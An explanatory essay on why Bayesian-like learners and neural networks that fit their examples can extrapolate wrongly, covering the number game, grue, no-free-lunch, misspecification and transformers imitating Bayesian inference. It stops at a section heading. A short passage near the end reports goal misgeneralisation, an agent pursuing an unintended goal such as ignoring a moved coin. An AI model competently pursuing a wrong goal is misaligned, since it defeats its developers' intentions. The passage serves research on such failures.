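# When Bayesian-like inference fails to extrapolate: models that fit the examples and miss the rule elsewhere

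## What does it mean for a model to behave as if it held a rule?

In Bayesian inference, a learner starts with a set of rules that might explain what it observes and gives each rule a probability. It then raises or lowers each probability according to how well the rule accounts for the observations. Statisticians do this calculation explicitly. Some neural networks, the trainable programs behind chatbots and much of current artificial intelligence, give answers close to those the calculation would produce, although nobody programmed them to do it.

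A learner of either sort can fit all its examples, predict well on similar cases, and still go wrong when it extrapolates to cases unlike its examples. How well it extrapolates depends heavily on what it assumed before it saw any data, as a guessing game with whole numbers shows.

### The number game

Joshua Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* studies a game in which a computer program accepts only some of the numbers from 1 to 100. The program follows a concept hidden from the player, such as "x is odd" or "x is between 30 and 45". The player sees a few numbers picked at random from those the program accepts, then judges how likely it is to accept others.

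After seeing the single example 16, the eight players rated 8 only a little higher than 9, and 17 only a little higher than 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two nearly 1 and other numbers nearly 0. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple arithmetic rule, their ratings fell gradually with distance from the examples.

Logic alone dictates none of these answers. The number 16 fits "square numbers", "numbers ending in 6", "97 and 16" and infinitely many other concepts, as Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, points out. Tenenbaum explained the players' choices with a Bayesian model. Its hypothesis space, the set of rules it can consider, has 5,083 members. Some are mathematical (odd numbers, primes, multiples and powers of small numbers, numbers with the same last digit) and the others are all the intervals of consecutive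 numbers. Each rule h has a prior, p(h), which is its probability before any examples arrive. It also has a likelihood, p(X | h), which is the probability of drawing exactly the examples X if h is the true rule. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the probability of the rule once the examples are in:

p(h | X) = p(X | h) p(h) / Σ p(X | h′) p(h′)

The sum in the denominator runs over every rule in the hypothesis space, so that the posteriors add up to 1.

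If the program draws its examples at random from a concept with |h| members, each member has a 1/|h| chance of being drawn, so n examples together have a likelihood of (1/|h|)ⁿ. A rule that excludes any of the examples has a likelihood of zero. Among the rules that fit, smaller ones have a higher likelihood, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle.

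To predict whether a new number belongs, the model adds up the posterior probabilities of all the rules that contain it, rather than picking one rule. This sum, the posterior predictive, accounts for both patterns in the human ratings. The predictions change gradually from number to number when the posterior is spread over many rules, and become all-or-none when nearly all of it is on one rule. The full model explained 91% of the variation in the ratings. A version without the size principle explained 74%, and a version that used only the smallest rule that fit the examples explained 47%.

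### Why the answer for 32 comes from the prior

In *Bayesian concept learning*, lecture notes on this model, Murphy (2007) works through the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64. "Powers of two" has six members in the range (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) and "even numbers" has 50. The likelihoods are therefore (1/6)⁴, about 7.7 in ten thousand, and (1/50)⁴, about 1.6 in ten million. The ratio is (50/6)⁴, or roughly 4,800 to 1 in favour of powers of two. If the concept were "even numbers", four random draws that all happened to be powers of two would be a suspicious coincidence. A learner who initially thought "even numbers" a hundred times more probable would still end up favouring powers of two by about 48 to 1.

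The calculation depends on an assumption about how the examples were chosen. If someone instead picks numbers without regard to the rule and labels each one as in or out, every rule that fits has the same likelihood, whatever its size. Murphy takes three rules that fit the four examples ("powers of two", "even numbers" and "numbers below 100"), weights them equally, and gets a probability of 2/3 for 88 and 1/3 for 87. Seeing more powers of two would not change these probabilities.

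Suppose again that the examples are drawn at random from the concept, and consider the rule "powers of two except 32". It has five members and contains all four examples, so its likelihood is (1/5)⁴. That is (6/5)⁴, or about 2.1 times, the likelihood of "powers of two". The odd-looking rule has the higher likelihood because it excludes 32, which is not among the examples. Only its low prior counts against it, so the prior decides the forecast for 32.

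The size of the effect is easy to compute for a learner that considers only these three rules and gives "powers of two" and "even numbers" equal priors:

| Prior of "powers of two except 32", relative to "powers of two" | Forecast that 32 belongs to the concept |
|---|---|
| Equal | 33% |
| One tenth | 83% |
| One thousandth | 99.8% |
| Zero | 100% |

All four learners in the table have seen the same numbers and applied Bayes' theorem correctly. They all accept 4 and reject 10 with near certainty, and they disagree only about 32. More examples may not resolve the disagreement, because each further draw that is not 32 multiplies the odds of the exception rule by another 6/5. Only evidence about 32 itself can rule the exception out.

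In machine learning, an inductive bias is what a learner tends to conclude when the data allow several answers. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* Told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid, one learner might guess that "3,4 -> 5" is also valid, while another might guess "3,4 -> 3" because it shares more characters with the original.

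A learner needs bias in this sense, because without some restriction on the rules it considers, a finite set of examples would support no forecast about anything else. Bias is also how background knowledge enters. Murphy gives the example of the numbers 1200, 1500, 900 and 1400. If they came from an arithmetic rule, 400 would be a plausible further example and 1183 an implausible one, but if they were healthy cholesterol levels, the reverse would be true. A Bayesian learner's bias consists of its prior and its hypothesis space. Murphy sees no sharp line between the two, since giving a rule a prior of zero amounts to leaving it out of the hypothesis space.

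### What "as if" leaves open

In Tenenbaum's model, the rules and their probabilities are explicit. With a person or a neural network, an observer has to infer any rules from the answers. A network behaves as if it held the rule "powers of two" if its answers on the tested cases match the ones this rule gives. It behaves as if it were Bayesian if its probabilities match the posterior predictive for some prior and hypothesis space. Neither claim describes what happens inside the network.

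Griffiths and colleagues draw on the vision scientist David Marr, who separated the problem a system solves from the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry it out. Answers that agree with Bayes' theorem may show only that the theorem correctly describes the problem. The system could be using another procedure that approximates the solution very well. Tenenbaum likewise suggested reading his model as an account of the problem, with separate brain circuits perhaps carrying out different parts of the work.

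Different mechanisms can produce identical answers. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), He, Wu and colleagues studied 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time, on the task of tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. All 30 were 100% accurate. The researchers then replaced the activity of chosen units with the activity that a different input produces, to find the smallest group of units that carried the answer. This group had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. They also built two networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs match exactly at a fixed delay, so no number of input-output trials at that delay could tell them apart. Examining a network's internals does not always settle which mechanism it uses. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks small enough for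 researchers to enumerate every candidate explanation, and reports that several circuits could reproduce a single network's behaviour and several algorithms could fit its internal states.

A difference between two mechanisms affects extrapolation only if they disagree on some possible input, and it causes trouble when they agree on every input somebody has tried. Saul Kripke raised a version of this problem in philosophy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* describes. Suppose that a person has only ever added numbers below 57. Their past answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", a function that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Asked for 68 + 57, the person says 125. Kripke's sceptic suggests that they had meant quaddition by "plus" all along, so the answer should be 5. The sum 68 + 57 has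 the same role here as the number 32 in the game.

Trained networks do divide in this way. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of brackets. Each of the million training strings either had properly nested brackets, as in `(())`, or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Counting brackets and checking nesting therefore give the same label for every training string. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on fresh strings of these two types. The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings of a type absent from training, such as `)(`, with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. One group of networks accepted these strings, consistent with counting, and another rejected them, consistent with checking nesting.

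A third, smaller group judged the new strings by their first symbol alone. This rule would mislabel half of the negative training strings, but these networks were almost always right on familiar strings, so they cannot have been relying on it there. They answered as if they held one rule for familiar strings and a different one for new strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks picked up the first-symbol rule early in training, and that later training suppressed it only on familiar strings. The number of layers, the training settings and the random starting point all affected which rule a network applied to the new strings, but its accuracy on familiar strings did not predict which one.

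*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes a similar pair of rules in grammar, for networks that learn to turn statements into questions. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into the same question. With "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first-auxiliary rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Networks that follow this rule score about 100% on sentences like the first example and about 0% on sentences like the second.

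Li and colleagues take the view, which philosophers of science call instrumentalism, that a rule describes a network well if it predicts the network's answers on new inputs, whether or not anything inside the network corresponds to the rule. Attributing a rule to a network therefore means predicting its answers on inputs nobody has tried yet. The bracket experiment shows that a high score on familiar cases is weak evidence for such a prediction.

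### How a network comes to imitate the calculation

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, and the strength of each connection is called a weight. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. Most leading general-purpose systems use a design called the transformer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the transformer's attention mechanism as letting the network draw on the most relevant parts of its input. A language model is usually a transformer that developers have trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a symbol. This long initial stage is called pretraining, and fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data. In-context learning happens after training, when the model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to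 its weights.

Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, trained a transformer with about 30 million weights to play the number game. They generated 100,000 practice rounds from Tenenbaum's model, each time drawing a rule from the prior, drawing examples from the rule, and adding test numbers with their correct answers. The training data contained no posterior probabilities, but posterior predictive forecasts have the lowest average penalty over many such rounds, so training on right and wrong answers pushes the network towards them. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on held-out sets of examples. Its forecasts correlated at 0.997 with those of the exact Bayesian calculation, and it produced each one without summing over the roughly five thousand rules.

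In a second stage the researchers fine-tuned the network on people's answers, and it moved away from the Bayesian model. On the test sets its correlation with human judgments was 0.81, against 0.66 for Tenenbaum's original, which suggests that the close fit to eight players had flattered the model somewhat. For the examples 66 and 78, the Bayesian calculation puts a probability of 0.53 on "multiples of 6" and 0.05 on "even numbers". The fine-tuned network answered as if "even numbers" had 0.46. Lake and colleagues obtained that last figure by searching for the mixture of a few rules, all from the original hypothesis space, that best reproduced the network's outputs. They acknowledge that the method may miss a rule that is not on the list. (Language models with no special training play the game differently again: OpenAI's o1-mini, in tests by Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization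 in Humans and Large Language Models*, leaned on mathematical rules and rarely generalised from a single example.)

Scientists use the same method to estimate the unknown quantities in a simulation, and call it amortised inference. As *PriorGuide* (2025) describes it, they draw parameter values from a training prior, simulate data from each, and train a network on the pairs until it approximates the posterior or the posterior predictive. The simulation and training happen once. After that, according to *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), some networks return samples from the posterior for a new observation in milliseconds, with no new simulations. The training prior determines which rules or parameter values the network is trained on.

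### Three kinds of uncovered region

An uncovered region is a set of inputs or rules about which the learner's training data and prompt contain little or no information. Wrong answers there can have different causes, so it helps to distinguish three situations.

In one case, the true rule is in the hypothesis space and has a reasonable prior, but the examples leave open what happens at a particular unseen input. The number 32 is such an input, and so are the wrongly ordered bracket strings for a network that could have learnt nesting. A single well-chosen example would settle the question.

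Rare rules are a different problem, because training did include them, though seldom. In the simplified prior that Murphy describes, 40 mathematical rules share two thirds of the probability and 5,050 intervals share the rest. Each mathematical rule has a prior of 1 in 60 and each interval about 1 in 15,000. Among 100,000 practice rounds drawn from this prior, a given mathematical rule would come up about 1,700 times and a given interval six or seven times. An exact Bayesian learner quickly overcomes such a low prior. After the examples 16, 18, 20 and 22, "numbers from 16 to 22" is already about ten times as probable as "even numbers", although its prior was only about 1/250 as large. A network has to approximate this update after very little practice on the rule in question. Practice on neighbouring intervals may or may not carry over, and a network could approximate the update poorly for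 rare rules and still have an excellent average score.

The last case is a rule outside the support, which is the set of everything a distribution gives more than zero probability. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a rule with zero prior probability stays at zero whatever the examples. Suppose the hidden concept is "powers of two except 32" and the hypothesis space lacks it, which statisticians call misspecification. Each new example then makes the learner more confident in "powers of two", and it wrongly approaches certainty that 32 belongs to the concept. A network need not follow this arithmetic, because its answers come from its weights and not from an explicit list of rules. Only experiments can show whether it will answer correctly for a rule it never met in training, fall back on a familiar one, or produce answers that fit no recognisable rule.

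An exact Bayesian learner treats a rule with a tiny prior very differently from a rule with a prior of zero. A network with finite training may not, because it may have had no practice on either. Lake and colleagues ran a second test with coloured shapes, in which one of the concepts was "the largest blue object in the set". None of the 200,000 practice rounds had used an equivalent rule, and they describe some of the concepts in this test as either highly unlikely under the prior or outside the hypothesis space. The network partly endorsed a blue object that was not the largest, as if the simpler rule "blue" were still possible.

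## Why can a rule that fits every observation fail elsewhere?

Networks that imitate Bayesian inference can extrapolate badly because they imitate it imperfectly, but exact inference has limits too. The number game showed two that also apply outside it. When rules fit the observations equally well, the choice between them depends on the prior, and a learner whose hypothesis space lacks the true rule can become more confident in a false one.

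### Green and grue emeralds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked why some patterns in past observations support predictions and others do not. Observing that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but observing that one man in a room is a third son does not support the claim that every man in the room is, although the two inferences have the same form.

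Nelson Goodman's best-known example concerns a gemologist who examined many emeralds before some date t and found them all green. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green and was examined before t, or if it is blue and was not examined before t. Every emerald the gemologist examined is therefore both green and grue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, these observations confirm "all emeralds are grue" exactly as strongly as "all emeralds are green". Yet if all emeralds are grue, any emerald first examined after t will be blue.

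A Bayesian learner has the same problem. Both rules give every observed colour a probability of 1, so their likelihoods are equal and the ratio of their posteriors equals the ratio of their priors. A learner who begins by thinking "green" a thousand times more probable than "grue" still thinks so after observing a million emeralds before t. Those emeralds count heavily against other rules, such as "half of all emeralds are green", but only an emerald observed after t can distinguish "green" from "grue".

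Goodman argued that we can't rule out "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions need a date depends on the language one starts from. The word "bleen" applies to things that were examined before t and are blue, or were not examined before t and are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would need a date to define "green", as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen". The two sets of definitions are symmetric, so no test of grammar or meaning can identify the suspicious word. Goodman instead preferred "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in far more of their past predictions. Entrenchment describes how people choose between the hypotheses, but it does not guarantee that they choose correctly.

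The riddle shows that observations and the logical form of a hypothesis are not enough to determine a forecast. A learner may well have good reason to give "grue" a tiny prior and "green" a much larger one, but that reason has to come from something other than the emeralds examined so far.

### Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert proved a result about all possible patterns at once. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, so there are eight kinds. If each kind is either tasty or not, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for which kinds are tasty.

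Suppose that a learner has tasted six of the eight kinds. Exactly four of the 256 rules agree with all six results, and they cover every combination of answers for the two remaining kinds:

| Seventh kind | Eighth kind | Errors if the learner predicts "not tasty" for both | Errors if it predicts "tasty" for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tasty | Not tasty | 0 | 2 |
| Not tasty | Tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Tasty | Not tasty | 1 | 1 |
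| Tasty | Tasty | 2 | 0 |

Each learner makes one error on average, and so does a learner that gives a different answer for each kind. Using the first six results more cleverly would not change this average.

The general theorem is that, if every possible rule gets equal weight, all learning algorithms have the same average error rate on inputs absent from the training data. For yes-or-no questions, that rate is one half. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, concluded that a large training set, a low error rate on it and a fairly inflexible set of rules to choose from do not together make a low error rate on unseen inputs probable. He also compared cross-validation, which picks the algorithm that does best on data held back from training, with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the one that does worst. Over all possible rules, each method beats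 the other equally often.

Wolpert's result depends heavily on the equal weighting. A Bayesian learner that used it as a prior would give each of the 256 oatmeal rules a probability of 1/256. After six tastings, four rules would remain, each with a probability of 1/4, and the forecast for either untasted kind would be exactly 50%. This learner applies Bayes' theorem perfectly but never extrapolates. Sterkenburg and Grünwald relay the objection that Wolpert's theorem therefore compares algorithms in a universe where learning is impossible. They add that Wolpert needs to justify the equal weighting and, in their view, has not done so.

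They accept a weaker statement that needs no averaging. Any algorithm that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where a different algorithm does well. Every such algorithm therefore has an inductive bias that is wrong for some learnable problems.

The disagreement has narrowed over time. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the uniform distribution over problems as a mathematical tool and does not recommend it as a belief about the world. An algorithm's performance depends on how well its bias matches the problems it is used on. But Wolpert insists that showing that the real distribution is uneven is not enough to justify a particular algorithm, because an uneven distribution could just as well favour a different one.

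### The reply that the world is regular

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure the regularity of data by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Among all strings of a given length, at most about one in half a million has a program 20 or more bits shorter than itself. A rule picked at random from all possible rules would therefore almost certainly produce labels that nobody could compress much. But when Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real image collections and data tables, most shrank to well below the size expected of random labels.

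They also found that neural networks favour simple patterns. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, gave higher probability to number sequences that came from short formulas, and larger versions did so more strongly. Untrained networks with random weights had the same bias. In another test, the researchers rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into the shape of images and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks predicted new cases well, although the tables had no spatial structure.

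This is a convincing answer to the claim that all learning algorithms are equally good in practice. It goes less far towards justifying extrapolation, as a bound that Goldblum and colleagues use makes clear. If K is the length in bits of the shortest description of a rule and n is the number of training examples, then with probability 1 − δ

error on fresh cases ≤ error on training cases + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

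For a rule with a 1,000-bit description that makes no mistakes on 100,000 examples, the bound on its error rate for fresh cases is about 6% at 99% confidence. This bound applies only to cases from the same source as the training data. If 1% of those cases fall in some unusual region, the rule could be wrong about that whole region and stay well within the bound. If the source never produces cases from a region, the bound does not limit errors there.

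A preference for simplicity also leaves a choice when two simple rules fit. The bracket-reading networks of Li and colleagues could have learnt to count brackets or to check their nesting, and both rules are short. Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language, which brings back Goodman's difficulty in a milder form. Switching between general-purpose languages changes a rule's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator, but a few bits may reverse which of two short rules is simpler.

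### When the true rule is missing

So far the true rule has always been among the candidates. If its prior is zero, no observation can raise its probability, and false rules share the whole posterior.

Statisticians have worked out where this probability goes. The answer uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse a rule predicts the observations than their true source would. Let p₀(x) be the probability of an observation x under the true source P₀, and p(x) its probability under a candidate rule P. Then

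D(P₀ ‖ P) = the average of log [p₀(x) / p(x)] over observations x from the true source

The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. When a learner compares two rules, P and Q, each observation adds log [p(x) / q(x)] to the log odds in favour of P. On average this is D(P₀ ‖ Q) − D(P₀ ‖ P), so the odds shift steadily towards the rule with the smaller divergence. If P is closer to the truth by only 0.01, a thousand observations typically multiply its odds by about e¹⁰, or 22,000, and two thousand multiply them by nearly 500 million.

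Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of the allowed rules. If that set contains more than one rule, the posterior may not settle on any of them. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner allows only a 25% or a 75% chance of heads and initially considers them equally likely. The odds in favour of 75% are always 3 raised to the power of heads minus tails, so a surplus of ten heads gives odds of 59,049 to 1. As the tosses continue, the surplus keeps changing sign, so the learner never stops switching between the two wrong values, even though it is nearly certain of one or the other most of the time.

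*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) gives conditions under which the posterior concentrates around the closest rule, when there is a single closest one, and shows how fast this happens. The observations must be independent and come from one unchanging source, the prior must put enough probability near the closest rule, and the hypothesis space must not be too complex. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the usual requirement on the prior is not enough by itself to guarantee this concentration.

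Misspecification can be harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a learner that wrongly assumes bell-shaped measurement errors can still recover the right curve if its hypothesis space includes that curve. Extrapolation becomes a problem when the hypothesis space leaves the curve out. The divergence is an average over the observations that the source produces, so a rule's errors where there are no observations don't increase it.

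### Fitting a line to a parabola

Suppose the true rule is y = x², and a learner measures y with tiny errors at points spread evenly from x = 0 to x = 1. The learner considers only straight lines with Gaussian noise of any size. The closest of these to the truth is the line with the smallest average squared error over the interval.

The slope of the least-squares line is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. Both equal 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line passes through the average point, where x is 1/2 and y is 1/3, so its equation is y = x − 1/6. Its typical (root-mean-square) error on the interval is √(1/180), or about 0.075, which the learner attributes to noise.

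At x = 3 the line gives 2.83, but the true value is 9. The learner's uncertainty is larger away from the data. With n observations and a nearly flat prior, its standard deviation for the height of the line is about 0.075/√n at the centre of the data and 0.65/√n at x = 3, nearly nine times as large. But both figures shrink as n grows. At x = 3, the standard deviation is 0.065 after 100 observations and 0.0065 after 10,000, while the estimate stays at about 2.83 and the error at about 6.17. The learner assumes that the true rule is a line, so its standard deviation reflects only uncertainty about which line is right.

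If the measurements come from between x = 2 and x = 3 instead, the same learner converges to y = 5x − 6.17. This line also has a typical error of 0.075 on the measurements it was fitted to.

| x | True value | Line learnt from 0 to 1 | Line learnt from 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.17 | −6.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | −3.67 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 2.33 | 6.33 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.83 | 8.83 |

A line fitted to part of a parabola approximates only that part, and its slope depends on which part the learner observed. Similarly, researchers have recovered different force laws from different samples of a single network's predictions about orbits.

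A careful statistician would notice the problem in this example, because the line is too low at both ends of the interval and too high in the middle, which random noise would not produce. Adding curves with an x² term to the hypothesis space would let the learner find the true rule. But a bigger hypothesis space brings back the difficulty with the emeralds. A curve that follows x² up to x = 1 and then continues as the straight line 2x − 1 fits every measurement between 0 and 1 as well as the parabola does, and at x = 3 it gives 5 instead of 9. If the learner allows both curves, no amount of data from the interval will distinguish them, and its forecast at x = 3 is an average of 5 and 9 weighted by the prior.

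### Weights that the data never constrain

Bayesian neural networks have this second difficulty on a large scale. Ordinary training produces one value for each weight and, with the usual penalty on large weights, approximates the most probable set of weights. A Bayesian neural network instead has a posterior distribution over its weights, and it predicts by averaging the predictions of many sets of weights from that distribution. Many researchers expected this to help on unfamiliar inputs, because networks that agree on the training data may disagree elsewhere, and their average would then be suitably uncertain.

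Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found that Bayesian averaging can make a network less accurate when the test images differ from the training images. They sampled from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a very slow method that researchers usually treat as the gold standard. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the Bayesian network was over five percentage points more accurate than an ordinarily trained network on normal test images. When the test images were heavily pixelated, its accuracy was 44%, against 69% for the ordinarily trained network.

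One explanation uses the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, in which the corner pixels are always black and have the value zero. The network multiplies each pixel by a weight, and since zero times any weight is zero, the training images contain no information about a corner pixel's weight. Its posterior is therefore the same as its prior. Ordinary training pushes the weight to zero because the penalty on large weights is all that affects it. If noise later gives the corner pixel a nonzero value, the ordinary network multiplies it by zero, while every sample from the Bayesian posterior multiplies it by a random number.

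In a model that simply adds up its weighted inputs, these random numbers cancel in the average, and Izmailov and colleagues note that linear models mostly escape the problem for this reason. But the networks in question replace negative sums with zero before passing them on. If a weight has a bell-curve prior centered on zero with standard deviation α, and a pixel has brightness x, their product, considered alone, averages zero before this step and about 0.4αx after it, so the noise systematically shifts the input to the next layer.

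The same holds for any weighted sum of inputs that stays constant throughout training. For instance, if two neighbouring pixels always have equal values, the data don't constrain the network's response to a difference between them. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the digits in the 50 directions along which the training images varied least. The noise reduced the Bayesian average's accuracy but hardly affected the ordinary network. Noise in the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally.

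The fault lay in the prior rather than in Bayes' theorem. The hypothesis space contained a good network, since ordinary training found one, but the prior treated a corner pixel as just as likely to matter as a pixel in the middle of the digit. Izmailov and colleagues therefore designed a prior, EmpCov, that keeps weights small along directions in which the training inputs barely vary. EmpCov made the Bayesian networks more accurate on most kinds of altered image, though they still did worse than ordinary training when the contrast changed.

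EmpCov builds in the assumption that whatever never varied in training does not matter. This suits camera noise, but it could be badly wrong for a medical measurement that was the same for every patient in the training data and differs for the next one. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, argue that if a feature hardly varied in training, its effect could be large or small, so a new case with a different value should make the forecast less certain. They let the prior depend on the new input, and report better accuracy and better uncertainty estimates than existing methods on synthetic and real data. Whether a learner should ignore an unfamiliar change or become less certain depends on what the change means, which it cannot determine from the training data.

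Later experiments mostly confirm the 2021 finding for careful sampling from the posterior with standard priors. *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* (2022) reports that ShiftMatch, a correction for altered inputs, outperformed EmpCov and also improved ordinarily trained networks. In *Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2024), Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was again generally the least accurate method on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. A new sampler that closely imitated it did well under mild corruption but very badly under severe corruption. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports a counterexample in which Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was the more accurate method on a small curve-fitting problem with some input regions left out of training. The inputs still varied during training, so the dead-pixel mechanism may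 not have applied.

Averaging methods that need less computation have a better record. In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise stages of sleep in electrical recordings from ordinary mice. They then tested nine approximate Bayesian methods, not including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, on five other groups of animals, including mice with narcolepsy, mice from other laboratories, and rats. Averaging generally improved accuracy on these groups, but brought only modest gains on familiar mice. The best methods combined several separately trained networks. This fits Izmailov and colleagues' account, because training has already pushed each network's unconstrained weights towards zero. Sørensen and colleagues still consider it unsettled whether approximate Bayesian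 averaging reliably helps when the inputs change.

### One score, many networks

Ordinary training returns one of the rules that fit rather than averaging over them, and which one it returns can depend on chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on held-out data from the training source but behave differently in use. They found examples in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and the prediction of illness from health records. In many of these, the networks differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

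Izmailov and colleagues identify one way a rule can fit every observation and fail elsewhere. Without a penalty on large weights, training leaves any weight that the data don't constrain at its random starting value. Two runs can therefore agree on every familiar input and diverge as soon as an input that was unused in training becomes active. The 2025 bracket networks are a cleaner case because Li and colleagues knew both competing rules.

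The same problem can affect what a system tries to achieve. In reinforcement learning, developers train an agent by rewarding it for good results, but an unintended goal may earn the same rewards throughout training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the term goal misgeneralisation for cases in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting. In its best-known experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the far end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran to the end without it. More varied training levels reduced the problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes this from incompetence in a new setting, and warns that better planning could worsen the outcome if an agent's goal is wrong. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025)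 analyses two training objectives mathematically. Agents trained to maximise average reward can misgeneralise because situations that distinguish the two goals may be too rare to affect the average. The other objective uses regret, which is the shortfall from the best achievable reward, and minimises it in the situation where it is largest. The paper proves that agents which come close to this objective avoid the problem. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, but they did not always find a policy that met the objective.

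## How closely do trained transformers match Bayesian inference?

Lake and colleagues trained a transformer on the number game, and its forecasts came close to exact Bayesian forecasts because of how training penalises errors. For the same reason, the match may not extend to unusual inputs.

### Why training favours the posterior predictive

Suppose developers generate each training sequence by drawing a task θ from a prior and then sampling the sequence from that task. The task might be a coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time. Given the start of the sequence, c, the network assigns each possible next token y a probability q(y | c). Its penalty is −log q(y | c) for the token that actually follows, which is large if the network gave that token a low probability.

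Among all sequences that start with c, the share that continue with y is

p(y | c) = Σ p(y | θ, c) p(θ | c)

where the sum runs over the tasks. This is the posterior predictive. If the two coins are equally common, a first toss of heads raises the probability of the 80% coin to 0.8, so the second toss is heads with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Anyone who counted the training sequences that start with heads would find that about 68% of them continue with heads.

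The network's average penalty after c is a fixed amount that no forecaster can avoid, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p ‖ q), so the loss is lowest when q equals the posterior predictive p. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) states this as a theorem that holds for any network design. The theorem identifies the best forecast but does not guarantee that a particular network can represent it or that training will find it. If training penalises squared error instead, the best forecast is the average of the possible values, weighted by their posterior probability.

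Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained one small transformer on these two coins and another on coins with every bias from 0 to 1. They then tested both transformers on the two coins. Over 256 tosses, the loss of the transformer trained on the two coins was 2.293 bits lower than the other's. For exact Bayesian learners with the corresponding priors, the difference was 2.290 bits.

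Averaged over all starts, a network's loss exceeds the minimum by

Σ p(c) D(p(· | c) ‖ q(· | c))

so each start counts in proportion to how often it occurs in training. If a certain kind of start occurs in one sequence in a million, a forecast that is 10 bits worse there adds only 0.00001 bits to the average. If it never occurs, training gives no reason to prefer any forecast over another. Exact inference may have no answer either, because when every training task gives c a probability of zero, Bayes' theorem divides zero by zero.

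A network's predictions on such sequences depend on its inductive bias. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, trained 45 tiny transformers on groups of three symbols, one for a cause and two for its effects, in shuffled order. The symbols came from three separate alphabets, each with a different probability that an effect matched its cause (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9). For one alphabet, the researchers removed from training every case in which the network would predict the cause after seeing both effects. With a matching probability of 0.8, two effects that agree should give odds of 16 to 1 on the cause. The networks did far better than a random baseline on the missing cases and represented the three alphabets in similar ways, but their divergence from the exact answer on those cases was about ten times their overall average.

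### The first account of in-context learning as inference

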